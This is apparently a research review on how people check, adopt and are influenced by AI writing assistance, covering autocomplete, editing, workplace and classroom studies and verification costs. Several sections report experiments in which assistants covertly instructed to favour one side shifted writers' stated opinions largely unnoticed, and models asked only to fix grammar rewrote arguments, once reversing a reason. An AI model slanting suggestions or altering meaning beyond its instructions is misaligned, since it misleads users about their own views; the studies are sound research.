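Unlike a puzzle, which has one right answer, a draft mixes facts, tone and argument, so a writer can correct one part and keep the rest. The experiments also directed people's attention to the thing they had to judge, whereas nobody asks a writer to judge a particular fact in a draft. Suppose a writer wants a paragraph about a local museum and the assistant includes the year it opened. Without the assistant, she might have left a gap or a note to look up the year, which is equivalent to answering "I don't know". The film experiments suggest that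 she is less likely to do this when the text already contains a year. In this respect, writing with AI may be riskier than answering questions with it.

Writers also have advantages that the participants lacked. Shaw and Nave told the people they tested online not to use outside aids, so those participants could check an answer only by thinking it through. A writer can open a source and may know the subject well. She may also have far more than 10 cents at stake if a mistake appears under her own name.

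Planted errors in drafts have produced a similar pattern so far. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants wrote with an AI and judged whether its plans and drafts contained errors. They were generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on error-free ones. Part of that difference comes from how accuracy was measured, since someone who never notices anything wrong gets every error-free task right.

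## Experiments on what writers take over from suggestions without noticing

A writer can accept an accurate, well-written suggestion and end up making a different point from the one she would have made alone. Experiments that plant errors can't detect this, because the suggestion isn't wrong. Researchers instead compare people who write with an assistant to people who write without one, and they often set up the assistant to favour one opinion.

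### An assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 to write without help, 508 to use an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to use one that criticised it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When writers paused for about 1.5 seconds, a suggestion appeared, which they could accept word by word with the Tab key.

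To give the assistants an opinion, the researchers had the software add hidden instructions to the writer's text, such as one to explain why social media is bad for society. One instruction at the start was not enough, because the model's suggestions tended to support the other side when the writer argued strongly for it, so the software repeated the instruction just before the writer's last sentence. Judges rated a sample of the complete sentences the assistants suggested and found that 86% supported the intended view.

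Judges also rated each sentence that participants wrote. Participants without an assistant argued that social media is good for society in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios, not ratios of percentages. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% with the favourable assistant, and the share of critical sentences from 38% to about 55% with the critical one.

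Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% entirely from the assistants' suggestions. Even so, the assistants moved the average post by 0.29 on a scale from -1 (bad for society) to 1 (good). Haste explains only part of this shift, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose how long to spend, however, so the comparison doesn't show that slowing writers down would reduce the shift.

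The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants were probably not just trying to please the researchers, since only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about.

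Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Of those who reported having shared its view before the task, 10% said its suggestions were not "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who reported having held the opposite view. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second said yes.

These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. The question about balance asks as well whether the suggestions were reasonable, and a person may find one-sided suggestions reasonable. The average shift also doesn't show which participants changed their answers. The favourable assistant raised the share who thought social media good for society by 10 percentage points. This could mean that one person in ten changed their answer and the rest did not, so some participants who denied any influence may have been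 right.

### Agreeing with a suggestion

To find out how suggestions have this effect, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a similar assistant for *Reactive Writers*, then interviewed them while they watched a replay of their own session. Participants often spent their pauses reading the suggestions. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." In classic theories of composition, a writer instead begins by searching her memory for something to say.

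Participants then decided whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than thinking of a point themselves. But agreeing is easy, and someone may agree with dozens of statements about social media when only three or four would have occurred to her. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

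The researchers looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the assistants almost certainly caused this difference. People who saw more suggestions on a topic also wrote more about it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly from the assistant. This second result is harder to interpret because the assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so a writer who raised bullying herself would also have received suggestions about it.

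Most participants checked whether they agreed with a suggestion before accepting it. On average, those with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone, and suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. However, two interviewees said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

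The interviews also help explain why writers misjudge how much of a text is their own. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, and one argued that having turned down some suggestions meant they had not been influenced. This reasoning treats a text as the writer's own if the writer approved the words, wherever the ideas came from. Two participants wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, choosing every word themselves but writing on a topic the assistant had introduced. Similarly, the strong sense of ownership in the cover-letter experiment does not show where the ideas in those letters came from.

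### Warning people about the slant

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. On a five-point scale, these people ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone.

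A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, but got no suggestions while they wrote. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information cannot fully explain the shift. The shift also doesn't seem to depend on using the assistant's words, because it appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Many of these people probably disagreed with the assistant, which would make the group look less influenced than it was.

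The 2023 study asked people only after the task what they had thought beforehand, when the assistant could already have influenced their answers. The second experiment instead asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with or without biased suggestions from GPT-4. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's position among people who saw such suggestions, but not among those who wrote alone. About three-quarters of those who wrote with AI called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

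The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started and told others immediately after they finished, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci, whom Dolan quotes, says the team was very surprised that the warning failed. Williams-Ceci describes it as alerting people to the bias itself, although Science News compares it to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would be a weak test.

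This result casts doubt on the idea that an accurate mental model protects a writer. People who received the warning knew the most relevant fact about their assistant, but it made no measurable difference. Under the checking rule, the reason may be that a warning should raise p, the writer's estimate of the chance that something is wrong, but the check must also be able to find the problem. If she checks a suggestion for slant by asking whether she agrees with it, then d, the chance that the check succeeds, stays close to zero when each point is acceptable but the selection is one-sided.

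That explanation is speculative because the researchers did not design the experiments to identify the psychological mechanism. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. She also wonders whether a warning would work if it appeared beside each suggestion. The study measured only short-term effects, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasts or grows with months of use.

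Knowing about a slant may help more in a conversation than with autocomplete. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that chatbots persuade people less when they are perceived as biased. The study's stronger treatment also made respondents less likely to call the chatbot persuasive (d = -0.31) and slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally (d = -0.10). One possible reason for the difference is that a chatbot's argument stays separate from the user's own words, whereas an autocomplete suggestion finishes the user's sentence. But the studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

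### Measuring adoption in ordinary suggestions

The assistants in these experiments favored one side of a debate far more strongly than most commercial products do. Welzel and Vincent used ordinary suggestions that they had checked for accuracy, and studied how much of them ended up in people's writing. They recruited 54 people online and excluded seven who had used outside tools, leaving 47.

Participants read "After Twenty Years", a short story by O. Henry. In the story, Bob waits for his old friend Jimmy at the place where they agreed 20 years earlier to meet. Bob is now a wanted man, and Jimmy is a policeman. In one task, participants judged whether Bob was wise to wait, and the AI suggestion was a complete paragraph that answered the question. In the other, they retold the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, and the suggestion was a five-point outline with a note on what to focus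 on. Each person did one task with the suggestion and the other without.

The researchers compared each response with the suggestion in four ways:

- *Word overlap* is the number of different words found in both texts, divided by the number found in either. "Bob waited in vain" and "Bob waited out of loyalty" share two of seven words, which gives 0.29.
- *Structural similarity* compares the words in each text together with their grammatical classes, such as noun or verb. Despite its name, it depends partly on vocabulary.
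- *Similarity of meaning* uses a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
- *Sentiment match* compares whether the two texts are positive, negative or neutral about the same things.

Two people who write about the same story will both use words like "friend" and "policeman", even if neither has seen an AI suggestion. As a baseline, the researchers therefore also scored the responses that people wrote without AI against the suggestion for that task, which the writers had never seen. Each cell in the table gives the average without AI, then the average with AI.

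| Measure | Both tasks | Analysis task (full answer) | Creative task (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093, 0.108 (p = 0.050) | 0.104, 0.128 (p = 0.003) | 0.082, 0.087 (p = 0.582) |
| Structure | 0.025, 0.042 (p = 0.029) | 0.035, 0.061 (p = 0.022) | 0.015, 0.021 (p = 0.393) |
| Meaning | 0.642, 0.676 (p = 0.086) | 0.670, 0.707 (p = 0.257) | 0.615, 0.643 (p = 0.129) |
| Sentiment | 0.040, 0.092 (p = 0.004) | 0.070, 0.147 (p = 0.002) | 0.011, 0.036 (p = 0.021) |

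The suggestions had a measurable but modest effect. If a response and the suggestion each contained 100 different words, an overlap of 0.093 would mean they shared about 17 words, and 0.108 would mean 19 or 20. The match in sentiment more than doubled, but from a low base. Welzel and Vincent treat all these tests as exploratory because they ran many related comparisons on a small sample.

The effects were larger for the full answer than for the outline, but every full answer went with the analysis task and every outline with the creative one. The difference could therefore come from the task, or from outlines leaving writers more freedom. An outline also contains few words to copy, so a participant could follow all five points in order and still share hardly any vocabulary with it.

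Participants' accounts of their own use suggest that the four measures missed some borrowing, because they detect borrowed words and tone better than a borrowed plan. Of the 47 people, 37 said they had used the suggestion, and 22 of those had received the outline. So more people reported using the outline than the full answer, although texts written with the outline resembled the suggestion less. Among all 37, 22 mentioned taking direction from the suggestion and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing.

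These writers seem more aware of the AI's influence than those in the 2023 experiment, since 28 of the 47 said they would have answered differently without the suggestion. But the two studies asked different questions, and writers may also remember using text from a separate panel more easily than accepting a suggested ending to their own sentence.

### When adoption becomes a problem

Adoption, the carrying over of AI output into a person's text, is not bad in itself. A shop assistant who takes over a polite, accurate reply about opening hours has adopted nearly all of it, and nobody is worse off. Welzel and Vincent reserve "overreliance" for adoption that does harm, and name three situations in which adoption becomes a concern:

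- The writer doesn't know how far the AI has shaped her text.
- Adoption defeats the purpose of the task, as when a teacher sets an essay to find out how a student reasons.
- The text misrepresents what the writer thinks.

A similarity score cannot establish that any of these situations occurred. Two students might have identical scores, one because she borrowed a few useful terms and the other because he took over a judgement of Bob that he doesn't hold. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know what each student thought and what the assignment was for. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines the third situation from the reader's side. It defines distortion as a systematic difference, caused by the use of AI, in how readers perceive writers and their opinions.

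Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows users, as they write, how similar their draft is to AI output they have consulted. The user pastes in the output, and bars in a sidebar rise and fall as the draft becomes more or less like it. Four university students tried the editor by writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One said that a bar "jumped up" when they pasted in some AI text, and another tried to bring the bars down. A third concluded from the display that they could rely on the AI more.

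A study of four people without a comparison group can show only that some writers pay attention to such a display. A student who wants a lower score on the bars can also replace the AI's words with synonyms and keep its argument, and she may then take the lower score as a sign that the work is her own. She would need a measure of borrowed ideas, which were the hardest thing to detect in the main experiment.

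### Essays that do not take a side

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect on what people say. The researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as they liked. They write in the abstract that extensive use "led to" a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral.

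The experiment doesn't support that causal wording. The researchers randomised access to the model, but the 70% comes from comparing the 27 people who chose to use it heavily with the people who had no access. The other 28 people with access had the model write less than 40% of their text, and 12 of them refused to let it write any. People who have an AI write most of an essay may differ from those who don't; for example, they may care less about the question or have no firm view on it.

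An invented example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people would write a neutral essay with or without AI. In a group of 100 people with access, 50 use the AI heavily, including 34 of the 40 neutral writers, because undecided people are more willing to delegate. Then 68% of heavy users write neutral essays, compared with 40% of people without access. The rate is 70% higher among heavy users even though the AI did not affect whether anyone wrote a neutral essay.

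Comparing all 55 people with access to the AI to all 45 without it would avoid the problem, but would estimate the effect of offering people an AI, not of heavy use. The result is also weakened by the use of a language model to judge which essays were neutral, and by the paper giving the p-value as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another. The researchers also conclude that the essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but to show this they would need to know what each person thought about money before writing.

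Still, a real effect is plausible, and some of the heavy users' own answers fit it. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied. They noticed that something had changed but submitted the essays anyway, so writers who know they have adopted something from the AI do not necessarily undo it.

Self-selection also complicates another finding in the same paper, on peer reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026. Scores were a point higher on average in reviews that a detection tool classified as AI-generated than in human-written ones. The researchers chose papers that had received one review of each kind, so the quality of the papers doesn't explain the gap. But reviewers who delegate the job to AI may be more lenient, or may have read the paper less closely.

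### Edits that change the argument

The strongest evidence in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper comes from comparing how students and language models revised the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers later gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Since the students and the models started from the same drafts, differences between the people who wrote them cannot explain why the models' revisions differed from the students'.

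The students made small changes in varied directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. When the models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students changed each class of word by less than 5% in most cases. The models' revisions removed much of the first-person experience from the essays. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

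Large changes in wording don't always change the argument, and the researchers' numerical measure of meaning probably responds to style as well. They give examples of changed conclusions but don't say how many there were. In one clear example, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, which was instructed to edit for grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion.

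Proofreading is a poor way to catch such a change, because the new sentence contains no spelling mistake, grammatical error or false fact. A writer who reads closely might notice the contradiction, but if the model had also reversed the conclusion, the passage would have been consistent and its only fault would be that the student did not believe it. She can discover that only by comparing the text with what she meant to say. If she asked for an edit, she can compare the edited version with her draft, ideally with every change marked.

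A writer who uses suggestions from the first sentence has no earlier draft to compare with the finished text. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. Even two lines of notes would give a writer something to compare, though none of these experiments tested the habit. If the finished text differs from the notes, the writer still has to decide whether the assistant gave her a good reason to change her mind or whether she just went along with a sentence that sounded right.

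## How people check generated text at work and in class

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers chose the task and knew where the mistakes were. At work and in class, people decide for themselves whether a text deserves a check. Someone who sees only the unchecked document can't tell why the writer skipped it. There are three likely explanations, and each affects a different part of the checking rule, p × d × L > c:

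- The writer has a wrong belief about the tool. She thinks errors are rarer than they are, so her p is too low.
- She has a correct belief, but the stakes are low. She knows the text may contain errors, but L, the loss from an error, is small.
- She lacks the time or skill to judge the text. Checking costs more time than she has (c is high), or she doesn't know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake (d is low).

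Only a writer with a wrong belief would check more after learning how often the tool fails.

### What workers reported about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks they had used it for, and the researchers had 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate answers. Workers wanted the AI to create something in 374 of these, to find or process information in 303, and to give advice in 259. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and compared it with the hospital's guidelines.

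Participants answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically in each example, and said yes for 59%. This measure is broader than oversight, because some people counted rewording a prompt as critical thinking. When describing what they had done, 114 participants mentioned comparing the output with outside sources, and 23 mentioned checking sources the AI had cited. Others may have done these things without mentioning them.

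Participants also rated three kinds of confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. For each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, the odds that someone reported critical thinking were about half as high. A worker with a 60% chance of reporting it at one level of confidence would have a 43% chance one level higher. The other two associations were weaker and ran in the opposite direction. The odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task without AI, and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in one's ability to evaluate the output. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence in the AI for the particular task.

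These data are self-reported and correlational, and Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation. High confidence in the AI may lead people to think less, but thinking less may also keep their confidence high, because they don't find the AI's mistakes. A worker who checks a draft and finds three mistakes will probably lose confidence in the AI. The task may also affect both confidence and how much people think. Someone who asks ChatGPT to correct her spelling has good reason to be confident and little to think about. Self-reports also leave out checks that people skipped without noticing.

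Most participants thought AI reduced the effort of thinking critically, but evaluation was a partial exception. It took more effort with AI in 16% of the examples for which people rated it, compared with 4% to 5% for the other five activities, such as recalling facts or putting ideas together. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from producing material to overseeing it, in which people spend less effort on gathering information and drafting, and more on verifying the result and adapting it to their purpose. A lawyer in the survey complained that he spends valuable time checking AI's output because it makes up information to support whatever point he is arguing.

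Participants also described what kept them from thinking critically. The last column of the table, which is not part of the survey, matches their reasons to the three explanations.

| Obstacle | Participants who mentioned it | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 | Wrong belief, if the trust was misplaced |
| Difficulty improving the output | 72 | Lack of skill |
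| Difficulty judging the output | 58 | Lack of skill |
| A task that seemed trivial | 55 | Low stakes |
| Lack of time | 44 | Lack of time |
| Output that was secondary to the main goal | 14 | Low stakes |
| Checking was not part of the job | 11 | Low stakes for the writer |

The rows can't be added up because one person could mention several obstacles. Even so, wrong beliefs cannot account for most of these answers. Trust is the most common reason, but it covers very different cases. One participant wrongly believed that AI tools always gave truthful information. Another had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and never thought about checking the result, believing, probably correctly, that this was a simple task the tool could do "without difficulty".

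The other reasons have more to do with the job than with the tool. A sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal, and used AI to save time. A marketing writer left verification to another part of the team. This is sensible if the colleagues do check, but one of the sanctioned lawyers had also assumed that his colleague's research had been checked.

### Text that people submitted unedited

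The experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) is often cited as evidence that professionals hardly check AI text. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave marketers, managers, grant writers and other professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. The March 2023 working paper reports that 68% of this group submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited.

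In the later version of Noy and Zhang's paper, 33% said they had submitted the generated text unedited, and another 53% said they had edited it first. The main text doesn't explain why the first figure changed, but the later figure should replace the earlier one. Both figures are self-reported. The researchers also recorded each person's text every minute. These records show that people who said they had edited were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text. Most of their changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder.

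Participants' submission of almost unchanged ChatGPT text is evidence of high adoption, but not of overreliance. Experienced professionals graded the work, and participants could earn up to $14 in bonuses for doing it well. People who spent longer editing did not get higher grades, and those who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than its raw output. The tasks did not require precise facts, so checking facts would have found little to correct. People without access to ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, while those with access finished about 11 minutes sooner and received better grades. Under these conditions, it was reasonable to submit the text with few changes.

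The 33% figure is now dated. About two-thirds of the people given ChatGPT had never used it before, and their version ran on GPT-3.5 and could not look anything up. Current assistants can often search the web and return a whole report with sources. A press release with an invented sales figure would also need a different kind of check from a well-phrased email. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to take up some of the time saved in real jobs.

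### Whether a finished look discourages questions

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. A language model screened each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", meaning a document, app, piece of code or similar product.

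Users who made artifacts were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). They were also more likely to refine the result over several messages, which generally went with more questioning, so a lack of engagement doesn't seem to explain why they questioned less.

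Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. This would resemble the effect of long explanations, which made people more confident in an answer without making it more accurate. But Anthropic also gives two less worrying explanations, that facts may matter less for many artifacts, such as the layout of an app, and that users may check their artifacts outside the chat. The chat log wouldn't show a writer opening a source in another window or sending the draft to a colleague. The comparison also combines documents with software, so it doesn't show how large the difference is for documents alone.

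Weak checks can also look like good ones in the logs. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real, and a similar question to Claude could count as checking a fact. Finally, Anthropic is reporting on its own product and used its own model to classify the conversations. It has an interest in presenting its users as skilled, though the finding about artifacts is unflattering to them.

### Students who could use AI for half of a paper

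*Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) studied students in six Boston University writing classes who were allowed to use AI and taught how to use it. They received ChatGPT Plus subscriptions and practised verifying sources, recognising bias and writing prompts. They could generate up to 50% of a paper with AI but had to mark that text in blue. Of the 89 students, 50 let the researchers analyse a paper and 34 shared chat logs.

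Students used far less AI text than the rules allowed. It made up 8.2% of the words they submitted, and about half the students included none. In the papers that contained some, the share was 13.2%. Students asked ChatGPT to write something new in only 18.6% of the 290 prompts. They more often asked it to revise their text (24.5%) or explain something (23.8%).

Thirteen of the 50 students were writing in English as a foreign language. AI text made up 5.2% of the words in their papers, compared with 9.8% for the other students, which contradicts the assumption that non-native speakers rely on AI more. Whole paragraphs made up a larger share of their AI text (17.8% against 5.5%), and summaries of sources made up a much smaller share (2.2% against 37.4%). Nine of the 13 used no AI text, so these last two comparisons depend on four non-native speakers' papers.

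The marking rule may also have affected the comparison, because students did not have to mark passages of their own that ChatGPT had revised. According to Madsen Hardy and colleagues, 27% of non-native speakers' prompts asked for revision, compared with 13.1% of other students' prompts. Some of the help that non-native speakers received may therefore be missing from the 5.2%. The prompt figures are doubtful, however, because they don't fit the overall percentages. Non-native speakers would have to have written about 82% of all prompts to produce the overall share of revision requests, but about 35% to produce the overall share of requests for explanation.

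The study is good evidence that students who are allowed to use AI don't inevitably let it write for them. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the lessons made them selective. These students had signed up for classes that encouraged experiments with AI, discussed their drafts with the teacher in person and volunteered their work for the study. Students can also use AI selectively without checking what it tells them. For example, a student might ask ChatGPT to explain an article, believe a wrong explanation and repeat the error in her paper in her own words.

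### Documents that take longer to check than to produce

The students mostly worked with short passages, but agents return whole reports. According to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), reports from OpenAI's and Qwen's systems averaged about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, and Gemini's averaged over 9,000. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, these averages come to roughly 4,000 to 7,000 words.

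Two recent studies give an idea of how long it takes to check a report claim by claim. In *U-Lens* (2026), people could make five checks on a long AI response. Each check took an average of 3.5 minutes with an ordinary interface and 2.7 minutes with a tool designed to help. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people with a fact-checking tool spent about 24 minutes on a data-driven article and reached six verdicts, or one every four minutes. At these speeds, checking a report with 40 claims would take between 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. A reader with half an hour could check about ten of them at most.

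The checks were not very reliable either. In *U-Lens*, participants judged claims correctly 62.5% of the time with the ordinary interface and 72.5% with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may have chosen to check the most doubtful claims, so these percentages may not apply to a whole report. Still, they suggest that d can be well below 1 even when someone makes the effort to check.

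The length of a text is only a rough guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the time also depends on how new the content is, what evidence is available, how much the reader knows and what would happen if the text were wrong. A manager can probably check a long summary of her own meeting notes faster than one page of unfamiliar tax advice. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's work, such as a 200-line computer script, can take more effort than doing it oneself, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. This seems plausible for a long analysis, but less so for a list of dates.

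The problem is most extreme when many agents work together. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a collection of agent-written research with 53 items awaiting human review. If each item took three working days, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review them all. The researchers call this a rough estimate that is probably too low. They had found no major scientific error in the material they had checked, and the agents had corrected some serious mistakes themselves.

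Checking a sample would save time but could easily miss rare errors. If three of the 53 items contained serious errors, someone who spent 30 working days checking ten randomly chosen items would still have a 53% chance of missing all three.

People may also become less strict the longer they spend reviewing a text. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research in which people solving reasoning problems accepted answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer. At the time, it was an open question whether people reading long AI texts do the same.

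Making agents' work quicker to inspect doesn't necessarily make people's checks more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies in which people verified the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. These were question-answering tasks, so the result may not hold for long documents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight experiments it draws on predate agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about suggestions also apply to agents.

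### Telling the explanations apart

Some people skip checks although they know that AI tools make mistakes. In a survey of researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 31 of 75 AI users said they came across invented citations often or very often. Yet 13 of the 75 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 39 of 94 authors pasted in formatted references without checking them. The published totals don't show whether the people who often saw invented citations were the ones who skipped checks. The pasted references may also have come from a publisher's website rather than an AI.

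The survey also suggests that these authors might consider the stakes low because they expect false references to go unnoticed. Of the 30 peer reviewers who answered, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and about three-quarters of respondents thought peer review was poor at catching citation errors.

Employers can create the same incentive. Fahn and Li argue in a commentary that skipping verification is rational when organisations reward visible documents, because checking takes time and nobody sees it. Colleagues then have to deal with some of the mistakes. In a survey of 1,150 workers reported in 404 Media's *AI Workslop Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*, people described having to fix AI-generated work that looked good but lacked substance. Suppose a mistake would waste 5 minutes of the writer's time and 60 minutes of a colleague's. If there is a 10% chance of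 a mistake and a one-minute check has an 80% chance of finding it, checking saves the writer an average of 0.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes, but saves the two of them 5.2 minutes in total. Even with an accurate mental model of the assistant, the writer may therefore skip the check and leave any mistake for her colleague.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of a wrong belief about the error rate, using a language model as the reviewer. The actual error rate was 30%. When the reviewer was told this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. The prompt also specified what checks and errors cost, so the result mainly shows that the model responded to the numbers it was given. People may respond less consistently.

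In ordinary work, the explanations can also be hard to separate because a lack of skill can produce a wrong belief. A writer who knows little about tax law will notice few mistakes in the tax advice an assistant generates for her. She may conclude that the assistant is good at tax law and stop checking. If Lee and colleagues had surveyed her, she would probably have said that she trusted the AI, and her answer would not have shown that she was unable to judge its advice.

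## Warnings, expressed uncertainty, explanations and sources

A writer who can't judge tax advice by reading it needs some other sign that it may be wrong, and developers can add one to what the assistant displays. In the checking rule, a warning or a phrase such as "I'm not sure" should raise p, the writer's estimate of the chance of an error. A link to a source should make a check quicker (a lower c) and more likely to find the error (a higher d). Researchers have tested these features mainly on people answering questions, often with an AI that was wrong half the time.

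### Standing warnings

A standing warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", is the same whether a paragraph is flawless or contains three invented sources. It can raise the writer's estimate of how likely errors are, but it doesn't show her where to look. Suppose she believes that 2% of passages contain an error, and checking is worthwhile only above 4%. If the warning raises her estimate to 3%, she will still check nothing. If it raises her estimate to 5%, she should check every passage, although she expects 95% of them to be fine.

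Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two other remedies. They recruited 400 people online and analysed the results of 397. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered first on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. One group saw ordinary advice, and each of the other three saw a modified version:

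- *Disclaimer:* the advice included a reminder to verify it.
- *Highlighting:* red shading marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- *Implicit answer:* the advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as accepted if the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards it, and as bad if following it would not have improved the first estimate.

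| | Logic: bad advice accepted | Logic: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice accepted | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic questions, only the disclaimer was associated with less of both overreliance and underreliance, though neither difference was clearly significant (p = 0.05 and p = 0.2). Bo and colleagues also divided the share of good advice that people accepted by the share of bad advice they accepted. A ratio of 1 means people cannot tell the two apart. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions (p = 0.04) but did not change it significantly for the jars. Bo and colleagues tested 36 such differences, so about two p-values would fall below 0.05 even if none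 of the remedies worked.

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance on the logic questions, but people who saw them also seemed to reject more good advice. With the implicit answer, people rejected 55% of good advice on the jars instead of 20%. The paper gives p = 0.17 for this difference, which may be a misprint, since it gives p < 0.001 for a smaller difference under a looser definition of acceptance.

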